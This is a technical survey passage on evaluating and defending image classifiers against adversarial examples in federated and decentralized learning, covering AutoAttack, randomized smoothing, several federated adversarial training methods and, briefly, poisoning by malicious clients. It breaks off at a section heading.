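RobustBench uses AutoAttack so that every model faces the same test. AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to tune:

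1. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
2. The second works the same way but uses a loss based on ratios between logits, which helps when a confident model makes the cross-entropy gradient very small.
3. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores and no gradient.

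An image counts as robust only if the model labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. On the 2020 leaderboard, four published defences had clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35% or less. The model by Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the 46% they had measured themselves.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. *RobustBench* therefore excludes from its leaderboard models that make random choices or run an optimization loop during prediction, on the grounds that such defences often only make gradient attacks harder. It also invites adaptive attacks on listed models, especially where AutoAttack raises a warning.

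These rules limit AutoAttack's use in decentralized systems. ROBOSAC, for example, fuses messages from a random subset of vehicles. Standard AutoAttack is also designed for one model and one input, so it has no way to select which parties to corrupt or when to send each false message. Testing such a system therefore requires an adaptive attack.

The leaderboard is a useful yardstick for single models. The table shows the most robust model in each category, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The last column gives the highest clean accuracy of any ordinary model on the same dataset. All figures are percentages.

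| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.60 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.28 | 95.51 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

The best result in the first category has risen by about nine points since 2020, when it was 65.87%. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a model after adversarial training. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better unlisted models may exist.

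The last column compares models with different designs, which exaggerates how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Bunzel also compared 90 robust models with ordinary models of the same design. The average loss ranged from 4 points on CIFAR-10 with the l2 budget to 14 points on CIFAR-100.

Decentralized results are well below these records. For example, Li and colleagues' federated ResNet-50, trained adversarially, reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. But the record holder is a much larger network, so federated training explains only part of the difference.

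### Comparing budgets

Measured robustness depends strongly on the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for one training method on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.8% at an l∞ budget of 8/255, 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255.

An l∞ budget of ε allows a change with an l2 length of up to ε√n, which an attacker reaches by changing each of the input's n numbers by ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so an l∞ change of 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

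The table applies this to several common budgets. The last column shows how much each number changes if the attacker spreads the whole budget evenly.

| Budget | Image | Greatest l2 length | Change per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 36/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| l2 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| l∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| l2 4.5, pixels from 0 to 1 | CIFAR-10 | 4.50 | 0.081 |
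| l∞ 4/255 | ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 6.09 | 0.016 |

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* uses an l2 budget of 4.5. If its pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is nine times RobustBench's l2 budget and 2.6 times the largest l2 norm possible under an l∞ budget of 8/255. It would also let an attacker change 20 of an image's 3,072 pixel values from 0 to 1.

However, neither the paper nor the description of its code, *pFedDef v1*, states the pixel scale. The code takes its data handling from the earlier FedEM code. Many image programs standardize pixels by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly 0.2 to 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If this code does too, a budget of 4.5 corresponds to about 0.9 to 1.1 on the usual scale, which is still about twice RobustBench's l2 budget but well below 1.74. The paper's results are therefore hard to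 compare with other studies, although comparisons between its own training methods remain valid.

Each of the attack's ten steps changes a number by 0.01. Even if every number keeps moving in the same direction, the change has a length of only 4.43 after eight steps, so the attack has at most two steps left to improve once it reaches its limit.

Two budgets with the same l2 length can still differ, because an l2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few input values. An l2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times what an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows. *Auto-ART* found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between norms across ten models, so a good result under one norm is weak evidence of robustness under another.

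### What a decentralized test has to add

The measured robustness of a single model depends on the attack, the perturbation norm and the perturbation budget, so a test needs to specify all three. In a decentralized system, the result also depends on who attacks, which node is the victim and how the nodes' data differ.

Accuracy under internal and external attacks should be reported separately because an average of the two can misrepresent both. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, a federated model with adversarial training had an accuracy of 0.77 under external attack but only 0.30 under internal attack.

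The average over nodes can also hide a node with no protection. If nine hospitals have a robust accuracy of 0.50 and a tenth has 0.05, the average is still about 0.46. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* helps by reporting standard deviations as well as averages. For FedEM on CelebA, accuracy under internal attack averaged 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so many clients must have been near zero while a few did much better. Reporting the worst client's accuracy would show directly how little protection some clients had.

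Measured robustness also depends on which client attacks. When 40 clients all attack one another, there are 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. The average over these pairs measures robustness to an attacker who has compromised a random client. An attacker who could choose a client would use the one whose model is closest to the victim's.

A test should also vary the number of attackers. LUCIA, the defence for connected vehicles, fails against two attackers, which a test with only one would not have shown.

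Finally, a study has to report how much the nodes' data differ, and the usual scales can confuse readers because they run in opposite directions. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* uses a parameter β that is lower when clients' data differ more. Other studies use the share of a device's data that comes from its main class, which is higher when the data differ more. The direction of the effect on robustness can also depend on the method. When clients' data became more alike, FedEM became less robust, but a version of FedEM with adversarial training became more robust.

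### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate for almost any classifier. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an l2 length below

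R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the output. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The proof works because most noisy copies of a slightly altered image could also have come from the original, so the labels' probabilities cannot change much. In the worst case, a change of length d lowers the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These probabilities are equal when d reaches R.

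Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could lower the leading label's probability to 0.75 at worst, so that label would still be well ahead.

This radius covers RobustBench's l2 budget of 0.5, but not an l∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with l2 lengths up to 1.74. Certifying the whole l∞ budget with the same noise would require a pA of about 0.9997. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but makes the image harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius in this example.

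Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used this procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
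4. Set pB to 1 − pA, the largest value it could have, and compute the radius.

If the lower bound on pA is 0.5 or less, the procedure gives no certificate. With σ = 0.5, if 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, instead of the 0.64 that pA = 0.9 would give. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 1.9.

Certifying 500 images for each of ten clients takes about 500 million classifications. A phone could use only 100 noisy copies of each image, but the certified radius would then be at most about 0.75 with the same noise.

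Within the certified radius, the certificate holds however much the attacker knows, which makes it especially useful against internal attackers, such as a client with an exact copy of the model. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a client that skips classifying the noisy copies to save time loses the guarantee. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images.

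### Certified accuracy of federated models

*Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) combined smoothing with federated training. Each device computes adversarial examples against its own smoothed model and trains on noisy copies of them. The server then averages the devices' parameters as in FedAvg.

One study simulated 1,000 devices with 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and 100 devices took part in each round. Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with centralized training on the same number of images per round. Adversarial training without smoothing gave poor certified accuracy. A simpler way to estimate gradients made training two to three times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

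Chen and colleagues also found that differences between devices' data had no effect on certified accuracy. They compared devices whose main class made up 10% of their data (an even mix of ten classes) with devices whose main class made up 50%. This is a mild test, since many federated experiments give each client only two classes. The devices' data also overlapped. There were 1,000 devices with 500 images each, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so each image would have been on ten devices on average. This makes the devices more alike than real phones would be.

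Alfarra and colleagues asked when federated training improves certified robustness compared with local training. They divided the data evenly and at random among clients and trained with the same kind of noise they used for certification. Most of their experiments concern rotation and translation, which move pixels instead of changing their brightness. To certify against these, they used a similar method but added the noise to the angle or the shift. With noise uniform between −10° and +10°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 10° × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8°.

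When there were four clients, each had enough data to train an accurate and robust model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, federated training improved certified robustness to rotation by more than 20%. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst clients, even though every client had the same amount and mix of data. The gap under local training could be wider with more realistic data.

Clients can also add robustness after federated training. In another experiment, ten clients first trained a shared model without noise, then each trained it briefly on its own data with noise. For small amounts of noise, these models were clearly more robust than models that clients had trained alone with noise from the start. For larger amounts, the two methods were about equal with ten clients, but starting from a shared model helped with 100 clients, when each had little data. A client that wants a certificate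 may therefore benefit from joining a federation whose other members train only for accuracy.

Alfarra and colleagues then varied how far each client's model could drift from the average. Each client minimized

λ · (loss on its own data) + (1 − λ) · ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

where θᵢ is the client's parameters and θ̄ is the average over all clients. A small λ keeps the models close together, and λ = 1 lets each client train alone. For rotation and translation on CIFAR-10, the best of the values tested was 0.1, the smallest, and certified robustness fell as the local models moved away from the global one. Nearly every mixture still beat ordinary federated training, so a little personalization helped. The best value varied in their other tests, which included pixel changes and handwritten digits.

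This may be consistent with the evidence that differences between clients' models protect them from internal attacks, because those experiments tested inputs computed on another client's model, while a certificate covers every possible change to the victim's input. A model that drifts from the others may be harder to fool with a transferred attack but easier to fool for an attacker who has its parameters, and certified accuracy would show only the second effect.

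### Other certificates

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of classifications because it treats the model as a black box. Some networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change as the image changes. If the gap between the top two scores is 0.3 and can shrink by at most 1 for each unit of l2 change, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the label. Certifying an image this way takes only one classification, so it would suit phones and cars better, but the limit restricts what the network can learn.

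*LipShiFT* (2025) applies this idea to a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network. It tests models at a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, much smaller than the other CIFAR-10 budgets in the table above. The paper reports that its models do not yet match the best certified networks. It tests single models, so it gives no evidence on whether averaging clients' parameters would preserve the limit.

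Certificates for federated learning can also cover poisoning. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one participant can influence the trained model. This limit can guarantee that a prediction stays the same even if a few clients send poisoned updates. The method requires adding noise during training and tracking the privacy loss over all rounds, whereas randomized smoothing adds noise to the test input. A poisoning certificate therefore does not cover evasion attacks.

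## Adversarial training spread across many nodes

Adversarial training is the most common defence against evasion attacks. The defender builds adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues described the goal as a min-max problem. For a federation, the objective is

min over θ of Σₖ pₖ · Eₖ[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where pₖ is client k's share of all the data and Eₖ is the average over that client's examples. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on an input within the budget. Training searches for parameters θ that make the average of these worst cases as low as possible.

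Suppose a model gives a picture's true label a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.11. The worst permitted change to the picture lowers the probability to 0.1 and raises the loss to 2.30. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the 2.30, whereas ordinary training works only on the 0.11, which is already small.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the defender usually approximates it with PGD.

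### One round of training

Zizzo, Rawat, Sinn and Buesser brought this defence into federated learning in *FAT* (2020). The clients do the extra work, and the server averages their parameters as in FedAvg. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2026), in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, describe a typical round:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the clients.
2. Each client takes a small batch of its own images and picks some of them to attack, often half.
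3. The client runs PGD on those images against its current model and keeps their correct labels.
4. The client takes one training step on the mixed batch, which changes its model.
5. The client repeats steps 2 to 4 with new batches, attacking the updated model each time.
6. The client sends its parameters to the server, which averages them.

The adversarial examples never leave the client. They go out of date quickly, because a change that caused a misclassification before a training step may not cause one afterwards.

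Zizzo and colleagues attacked only part of each client's data to help training converge. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared this with attacking every image, using CIFAR-10 divided evenly among clients. Attacking part of the data gave a clean accuracy of 79.62% and a robust accuracy of 37.57% under 20 steps of PGD. Attacking every image lowered clean accuracy to 75.89% and raised robust accuracy to 42.16%.

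### What goes wrong in a federation

Zizzo and colleagues found that federated adversarial training gave much lower clean and robust accuracy than centralized adversarial training. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shah and colleagues found the same in 2021. Three features of federations help explain the gap.

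**Non-identical labels.** When Chen and colleagues gave five clients very different mixes of classes, the version of adversarial training that attacks every image fell from 75.89% to 46.96% in clean accuracy and from 42.16% to 26.74% under PGD. In another test, each client started from a well-trained shared model and trained for one pass over its own data. With one existing method, a client then labelled three of the ten classes with 74% to 93% accuracy and got every image of the other seven wrong. Averaging models this skewed makes training unstable.

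Adversarial training can worsen the problems that skewed labels already cause in ordinary federated learning. A client whose images are mostly cats learns to label unclear images "cat". It then generates PGD attacks against this biased model instead of the shared one, and training on those attacks can reinforce the bias. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe this feedback and cite Zhu and colleagues, who found independently that the inner maximization increases the differences between clients.

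The training objective uses the worst change to each input under the shared parameters θ, but after its first local step, a client attacks its own updated parameters instead. The more steps it takes before the next average, the further its model and adversarial examples can drift. Averaging more often limits the drift but requires more communication. Shah and colleagues proposed adjusting the number of local passes during training. The experiments with CalFAT and with transformers use one pass per round.

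**Weak devices.** A client that attacks a fraction r of its images with s steps of PGD does about 1 + r·s times the computation of ordinary training. That is 4.5 times for half the images and seven steps, and 11 times for every image and ten steps. The client still sends the same amount of data to the server, so a faster connection does not reduce the added computation.

### Correcting for skewed labels

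CalFAT changes the loss so that a client's model does not have to learn how common each class is on that client. Let πᵢ be the list of class proportions on client i, with a small constant added so that no entry is zero. During training, the client adds the logarithm of each proportion to the matching logit before computing the cross-entropy:

loss = −log softmax_y( f(x′) + log πᵢ ).

Here x′ is the adversarial example, f gives the logits, and softmax_y is the probability of the true label y.

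Suppose client A has 90% cats and 10% dogs, client B has the reverse, and a blurred picture could equally well show either animal. Under the ordinary loss, client A's model learns to give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and client B's learns to give it 0.1. With CalFAT, equal logits for "cat" and "dog" already produce these probabilities, because the logarithms added to the logits account for each client's class proportions. Both clients can therefore learn the same logits. The finished model leaves out the added terms when it makes predictions, so it gives each animal a probability of 0.5.

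The correction also gives rare classes more weight in training. At client A, the logit for "dog" must exceed the logit for "cat" by log 9, or about 2.2, for the two labels to be equally likely under the training loss. A dog picture therefore changes the model more than it would under the ordinary loss.

Chen and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the clients' parameters converge to the same values under the corrected loss but not under the ordinary one. The proof covers label skew but not feature skew. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting parameters, which may not happen with a neural network.

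The table shows their main CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for five clients with highly skewed labels and an l∞ budget of 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data attacked (Zizzo and colleagues) | 53.35 | 26.27 | 21.89 |
| All data attacked | 46.96 | 26.74 | 22.47 |
| FedGAIRAT | 48.42 | 27.20 | 21.96 |
| FedRBN | 47.80 | 26.30 | 21.33 |
| CalFAT | 64.69 | 31.12 | 22.91 |

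CalFAT's clean accuracy was 11 points higher than that of the best alternative. Its lead was almost 4 points under PGD but only 0.44 points under AutoAttack. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, SVHN and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Across all four datasets, clean accuracy rose by 10 to 26 points, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose by less than one point.

Even that small lead is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives CalFAT's accuracy under AutoAttack on a more skewed split of CIFAR-10 as 25.66% in one table and 20.35% in another. The evidence therefore supports CalFAT mainly as a way to recover clean accuracy without losing robustness.

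When the number of clients rose from five to 100, CalFAT's accuracy fell to about 41% on clean images and 12.51% under AutoAttack. With five clients, a larger network, ResNet-18, raised its accuracy to 76.73% on clean images and 47.85% under PGD.

### Attackers who hold the defended model

CalFAT makes the clients' models more alike, which helps both averaging and an attacker inside the federation. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* tested whether adversarial training protects clients from one another. Undefended FedAvg models had zero accuracy under internal attack. In the defended versions, each client replaced half its training data with adversarial examples generated with the same attack and budget as in the tests.

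The proposed defence, pFedDef, combines adversarial training with FedEM, the personalized method in which clients share several component models and each client weights them differently. Each client generates adversarial examples against its own combined model, adds them to its data and then trains as in FedEM.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under internal attack | Accuracy under external attack |
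|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Federated adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | Local adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Federated adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
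| Fake News | Local adversarial training | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

With federated adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.77 under attacks by outsiders, close to the 0.80 on clean images. Accuracy fell to 0.30 under attacks by insiders, because they could compute attacks on the defended model itself. On Fake News, the training gave no protection against insiders.

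The external figures may be too favourable. If the simulated outsider's model had no adversarial training, its weak spots would differ from the defended victim's. An outsider who also used adversarial training might do more damage.

Personalization raised accuracy under internal attack from 0.30 to 0.48 on CIFAR-10, a relative gain of 60%. The paper claims that pFedDef overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. That holds on CelebA and Fake News, where pFedDef matched or beat federated adversarial training on clean inputs and was much more accurate under internal attack. On CIFAR-10, however, its clean accuracy was 14 points lower. If every mistake is equally harmful, a CIFAR-10 client would gain from switching to pFedDef only if more than about 44% of its inputs came from internal attackers.

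A simpler form of personalization may work about as well. When clients trained the finished federated model further on their own data, its robustness to internal attack rose to a level similar to pFedDef's. Too much of this extra training lowered clean accuracy, as it did for undefended models. This method would still suit a federation that already uses FedAvg and does not want to train several component models.

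Attackers who cooperated by averaging their perturbations did better against undefended FedEM but not against pFedDef. The paper did not test a stronger attack that runs PGD on all the shared components at once.

### Sharing robustness with weaker devices

Some clients lack the computing power to run PGD during training. Under pFedDef, clients with computing power to spare can produce more adversarial examples to compensate.

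Suppose a phone and a laptop each have 1,000 images from the same distribution, and the federation's target is for half of all training images, or 1,000, to be adversarial. The phone can't generate any adversarial images, and the laptop can convert at most 70% of its data. If the laptop converted only 50%, the federation would have 500 adversarial images. pFedDef raises the laptop's share to 70%, which gives 700. The phone benefits because it uses the component models that the laptop helps to train.

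When the data come from several underlying distributions, the method tries to meet the target for each one separately, so a laptop holding street scenes would not substitute for a phone holding faces. It picks a client with spare capacity, gradually raises that client's share of adversarial images, and stops when the total shortfall no longer shrinks or the client reaches its limit.

In simulations on CIFAR-10, some clients could generate adversarial examples from 70% of their data, and the rest could generate none. Sharing the work this way increased robustness most when few clients had the resources for adversarial training, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. Robustness still rose as more clients had the resources, so sharing only partly made up for the missing computation.

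*Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong et al., 2021) introduced FedRBN, in which clients instead share batch-normalization statistics. A batch-normalization layer rescales a network's internal features using their mean and variance, which differ between clean and adversarial inputs. A client that never generates adversarial examples cannot measure the adversarial values, so it receives them from clients that do.

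Aldahdooh and colleagues object that FedRBN requires the server to see individual clients' parameters. That rules out secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined update. FedRBN also did not stand out in CalFAT's comparison, but that comparison concerned skewed labels, and FedRBN addresses unequal resources.

### Vision transformers

Almost all of this work used convolutional networks, but Aldahdooh and colleagues tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. Five clients trained on CIFAR-10, starting from models pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows results with FedAvg for four of the twelve designs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under seven-step PGD, in percent.

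| Model | Even split | Four classes per client | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 82.7 / 35.6 | 75.2 / 29.6 | 58.5 / 10.8 |
| ViT-B, a larger version | 96.9 / 28.0 | 95.6 / 14.4 | 87.8 / 5.0 |
| TNT-S | 83.5 / 36.9 | 74.8 / 31.9 | 57.7 / 11.9 |
| T2T-14 | 97.8 / 11.1 | 96.4 / 16.9 | 85.6 / 1.9 |

The designs handle patches differently. TNT-S also models relations between small areas inside each patch, while T2T-14 repeatedly merges neighbouring patches. T2T-14 and ViT-B were far more accurate on clean images but less robust, so clean accuracy alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. With two classes per client, only two variants exceeded 12% robust accuracy under FedAvg, a ViT-S variant at 13.4% and a TNT-S variant at 12.1%.

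These figures are probably optimistic. The tables report the best robust accuracy reached during training, seven steps of PGD is a fairly weak test, and the study did not use AutoAttack.

FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedGate had lower robust accuracy than FedAvg in 64 of the 72 comparisons with skewed labels, even though each limits or corrects the drift of clients' models, which should in principle help with skewed data. On evenly divided data, SCAFFOLD and FedGate usually matched or slightly beat FedAvg. SCAFFOLD doubles the data sent in each round, and the smallest model here already needs 82 MiB per client for a single upload.

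Aldahdooh and colleagues proposed FedWAvg, which changes the weights in the average instead. The server computes the cosine cₖ between the last layers of client k's model and the global model, then weights the client in proportion to exp(q·cₖ). The last layer turns features into class scores, so skewed labels affect it strongly.

Suppose four of five clients have a cosine of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.75. FedAvg gives each a weight of 0.20 if they have equal amounts of data. With q = 1, the fifth client's weight drops to 0.17. With q = 10, it drops to 0.03, and the others rise to 0.24 each.

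In the most skewed split, FedWAvg at the better of its two tested settings was more robust than FedAvg for ten of the twelve designs. For ViT-B, it raised robust accuracy from 5.0% to 13.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.8% to 83.6%. With four classes per client, FedWAvg was more robust in only six of twelve cases.

The paper proves that these weights never increase the average drift of the last layer compared with equal weights, but it does not prove that less drift means more robustness. Giving less weight to an unusual client could also be harmful. With ten classes, five clients and two classes per client, each client may hold the only examples of its classes, so a low weight would reduce what the shared model learns about those classes.

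### Shared data and activation functions

A more direct remedy for skewed labels is to give every client some of the same data. Dang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each CIFAR-10 class and sent a random portion of this pool to every client.

Suppose ten clients divide the remaining 40,000 images, so that each has 4,000 images from two classes. If every client also receives 40% of the pool, it gets 4,000 more images, 400 from each class. Its two main classes then each make up 30% of its data instead of 50%, and every other class makes up 5%.

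With two classes per client and no shared data, clean accuracy was 26.67% and robust accuracy about 25%. Sharing 40% of the pool raised them to 70.09% and 54.79%. These figures are higher than the 66.23% and 51.51% reported for evenly divided data without sharing, so part of the gain may come from having more training images. In the example above, each client has 8,000 images, compared with 5,000 if ten clients divided the whole dataset.

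Dang and colleagues claim that their method is better than CalFAT, but they compare their own results on a modified ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 64.69% that CalFAT achieved on a small network. With an ordinary ResNet-18, and without any shared data, CalFAT reached 76.73%, although the data was split differently.

Their robust accuracy of 54.79% also appears to have been measured against the one-step gradient sign method, with random noise added to the test images before classification. An adaptive attack could account for this noise, so the figure is not comparable with accuracy under AutoAttack, or even under PGD without the noise.

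Sharing data also conflicts with the usual reason for federated learning, which is to keep data private, so the participants need public images that resemble their private ones. A group of hospitals might use published scans or scans that patients have agreed to share.

The same study compared eleven activation functions, which make a neural network non-linear. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope jumps at zero, so smoother functions might give more useful gradients for both PGD and training. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU on either clean or robust accuracy, but Dang and colleagues conclude that none beat it on both. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that one smooth function, CeLU, did beat it on both when training used PGD with many steps. They compared the functions only in centralized training and then chose ReLU for the federation, so the results do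 not show whether a smoother function would help when clients' data differ.

### Filtering the input

Xiong and colleagues combined federated adversarial training with a filter in front of each client's model. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which expresses an image as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called its singular value.

The filter multiplies each singular value by a learned number before rebuilding the image. For example, if an image has singular values of 10, 4 and 0.5, and the learned numbers are 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the new values are 10, 3.6 and 0.1. The main pattern stays intact, and the faintest shrinks to a fifth of its strength. The filter is meant to learn to weaken the patterns that attacks rely on.

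Each client trains its filter and model together, weighting clean and adversarial loss equally and adding the FedProx penalty. In the published algorithm, the server averages the models but not the filters, so each client keeps its own filter.

The table gives the range of accuracies, in percent, across four attacks and two networks. An attacker computed the adversarial inputs on its own surrogate model with an l∞ budget of 8/255.

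| Data | Federated adversarial training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even split | 78.0–84.2 | 79.9–85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, non-identical | 45.1–49.0 | 49.9–56.8 |
| SVHN, even split | 42.9–60.4 | 45.6–64.0 |
| SVHN, non-identical | 23.2–32.9 | 25.0–36.3 |

The filter improved accuracy in every test, usually by 1 to 9 points. Accuracy was near or above 80% only on evenly divided CIFAR-10, where adversarial training alone did almost as well.

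These figures are higher than the 75.28% robust accuracy of the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the same budget, but they aren't comparable because the two tests measure different things. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which searches for a change that fools the model under test, whereas the attacker here never uses the victim's gradients. An input that narrowly fails to fool the victim therefore counts as a success for the defence, even if a slightly different change within the same budget would have worked.

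The gap between 0.77 and 0.30 for federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows how much access to the victim's model can matter. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the attacks lowered the accuracy of a centrally trained model of one design by at most 2.3 points, which suggests that they were weak against models unlike the attacker's.

These experiments cannot show whether the filter makes white-box attacks harder or only makes transferred attacks less reliable. A fair test would give the attacker the victim's model and filter and run PGD through both. The filter is a series of matrix calculations, so an attacker who knows its learned parameters can compute a gradient through it.

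### Training without a server

*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk, Vlaski and Sayed, 2023) adapts adversarial training to peer-to-peer learning. Each node has its own perturbation budget, so a node with an exposed camera can train against larger perturbations than one in a locked building.

Let wₖ be node k's current parameters, εₖ its budget and μ the step size. In each round, every node does the following:

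1. It finds the change δₖ, with ‖δₖ‖ ≤ εₖ, that most increases the loss of its current model on its own input xₖ.
2. It takes a gradient step on the altered input: φₖ = wₖ − μ · ∇L(wₖ, xₖ + δₖ, yₖ), where the gradient is with respect to the parameters.
3. It receives its neighbours' results and averages them with its own: new wₖ = Σⱼ aⱼₖ · φⱼ.

The weight aⱼₖ is the importance that node k assigns to node j. It is zero if the two are not connected, and the weights each node assigns add up to 1.

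Suppose node B is connected to nodes A and C, which are not connected to each other. Each model has one parameter, which starts at 1.00, and the step size is 0.1. On their altered inputs, A, B and C compute gradients of 1, −2 and 4, so the gradient steps move their parameters to 0.90, 1.20 and 0.60. A and C each give their own parameter a weight of 2/3 and B's a weight of 1/3, while B weights all three equally.

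| Node | After the gradient step | Averaging | New parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 1.20 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.20 | 1/3 × (0.90 + 1.20 + 0.60) | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 1/3 × 1.20 + 2/3 × 0.60 | 0.80 |

The gap between the highest and lowest parameters shrinks from 0.60 to 0.20. The average of the three stays at 0.90 because the weights that each node's result receives across the network also add up to 1. Node A's new parameter does not yet reflect C's adversarial example. The example's effect has reached B and will reach A in the next round.

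Cao and colleagues studied this method, known as diffusion, and a variant called consensus, in which a node averages its neighbours' parameters and applies its own gradient step in the same update. They analysed convergence for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards around a single minimum, and for convex and non-convex losses. The analysis assumes a small step size and a connected network, in which information from any node can reach every other. With a fixed step size, the nodes settle near a solution but keep moving around it, because each step uses only a sample of the data.

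For a strongly convex loss, that solution is the best shared model for the nodes' combined worst cases. A neural network's loss is non-convex, so the guarantee is weaker. It covers only reaching a point where the loss is nearly flat, and the model at that point may not be robust. Finding the exact worst change is feasible only for simple classifiers. For a linear classifier, that change moves the score directly towards the wrong class. For a neural network, each node has to approximate it, for example with PGD.

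In experiments on image classification, networks of nodes trained this way withstood attacks better than ordinarily trained ones. A node with a small budget can also benefit from its neighbours' adversarial examples, because averaging spreads what the neighbours learn from them. But averaging leaves each node with a close copy of its neighbours' defended model, which it can use to attack them. The method also depends on each node sending honest results, and a malicious node could use the averaging step to weaken the other nodes' defence.

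## How a malicious node can weaken the shared defence during training

Adversarial training protects a shared model only if enough nodes carry it out honestly. A malicious client can send updates that undo the protection, wait until training ends and then attack the other clients with ordinary adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li et al., 2023) calls this combination of poisoning and evasion "robustness unhardening". Unhardening leaves the model vulnerable to any evasion attack, whereas a conventional backdoor works only on inputs that contain its trigger.

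### Replacing the robust model

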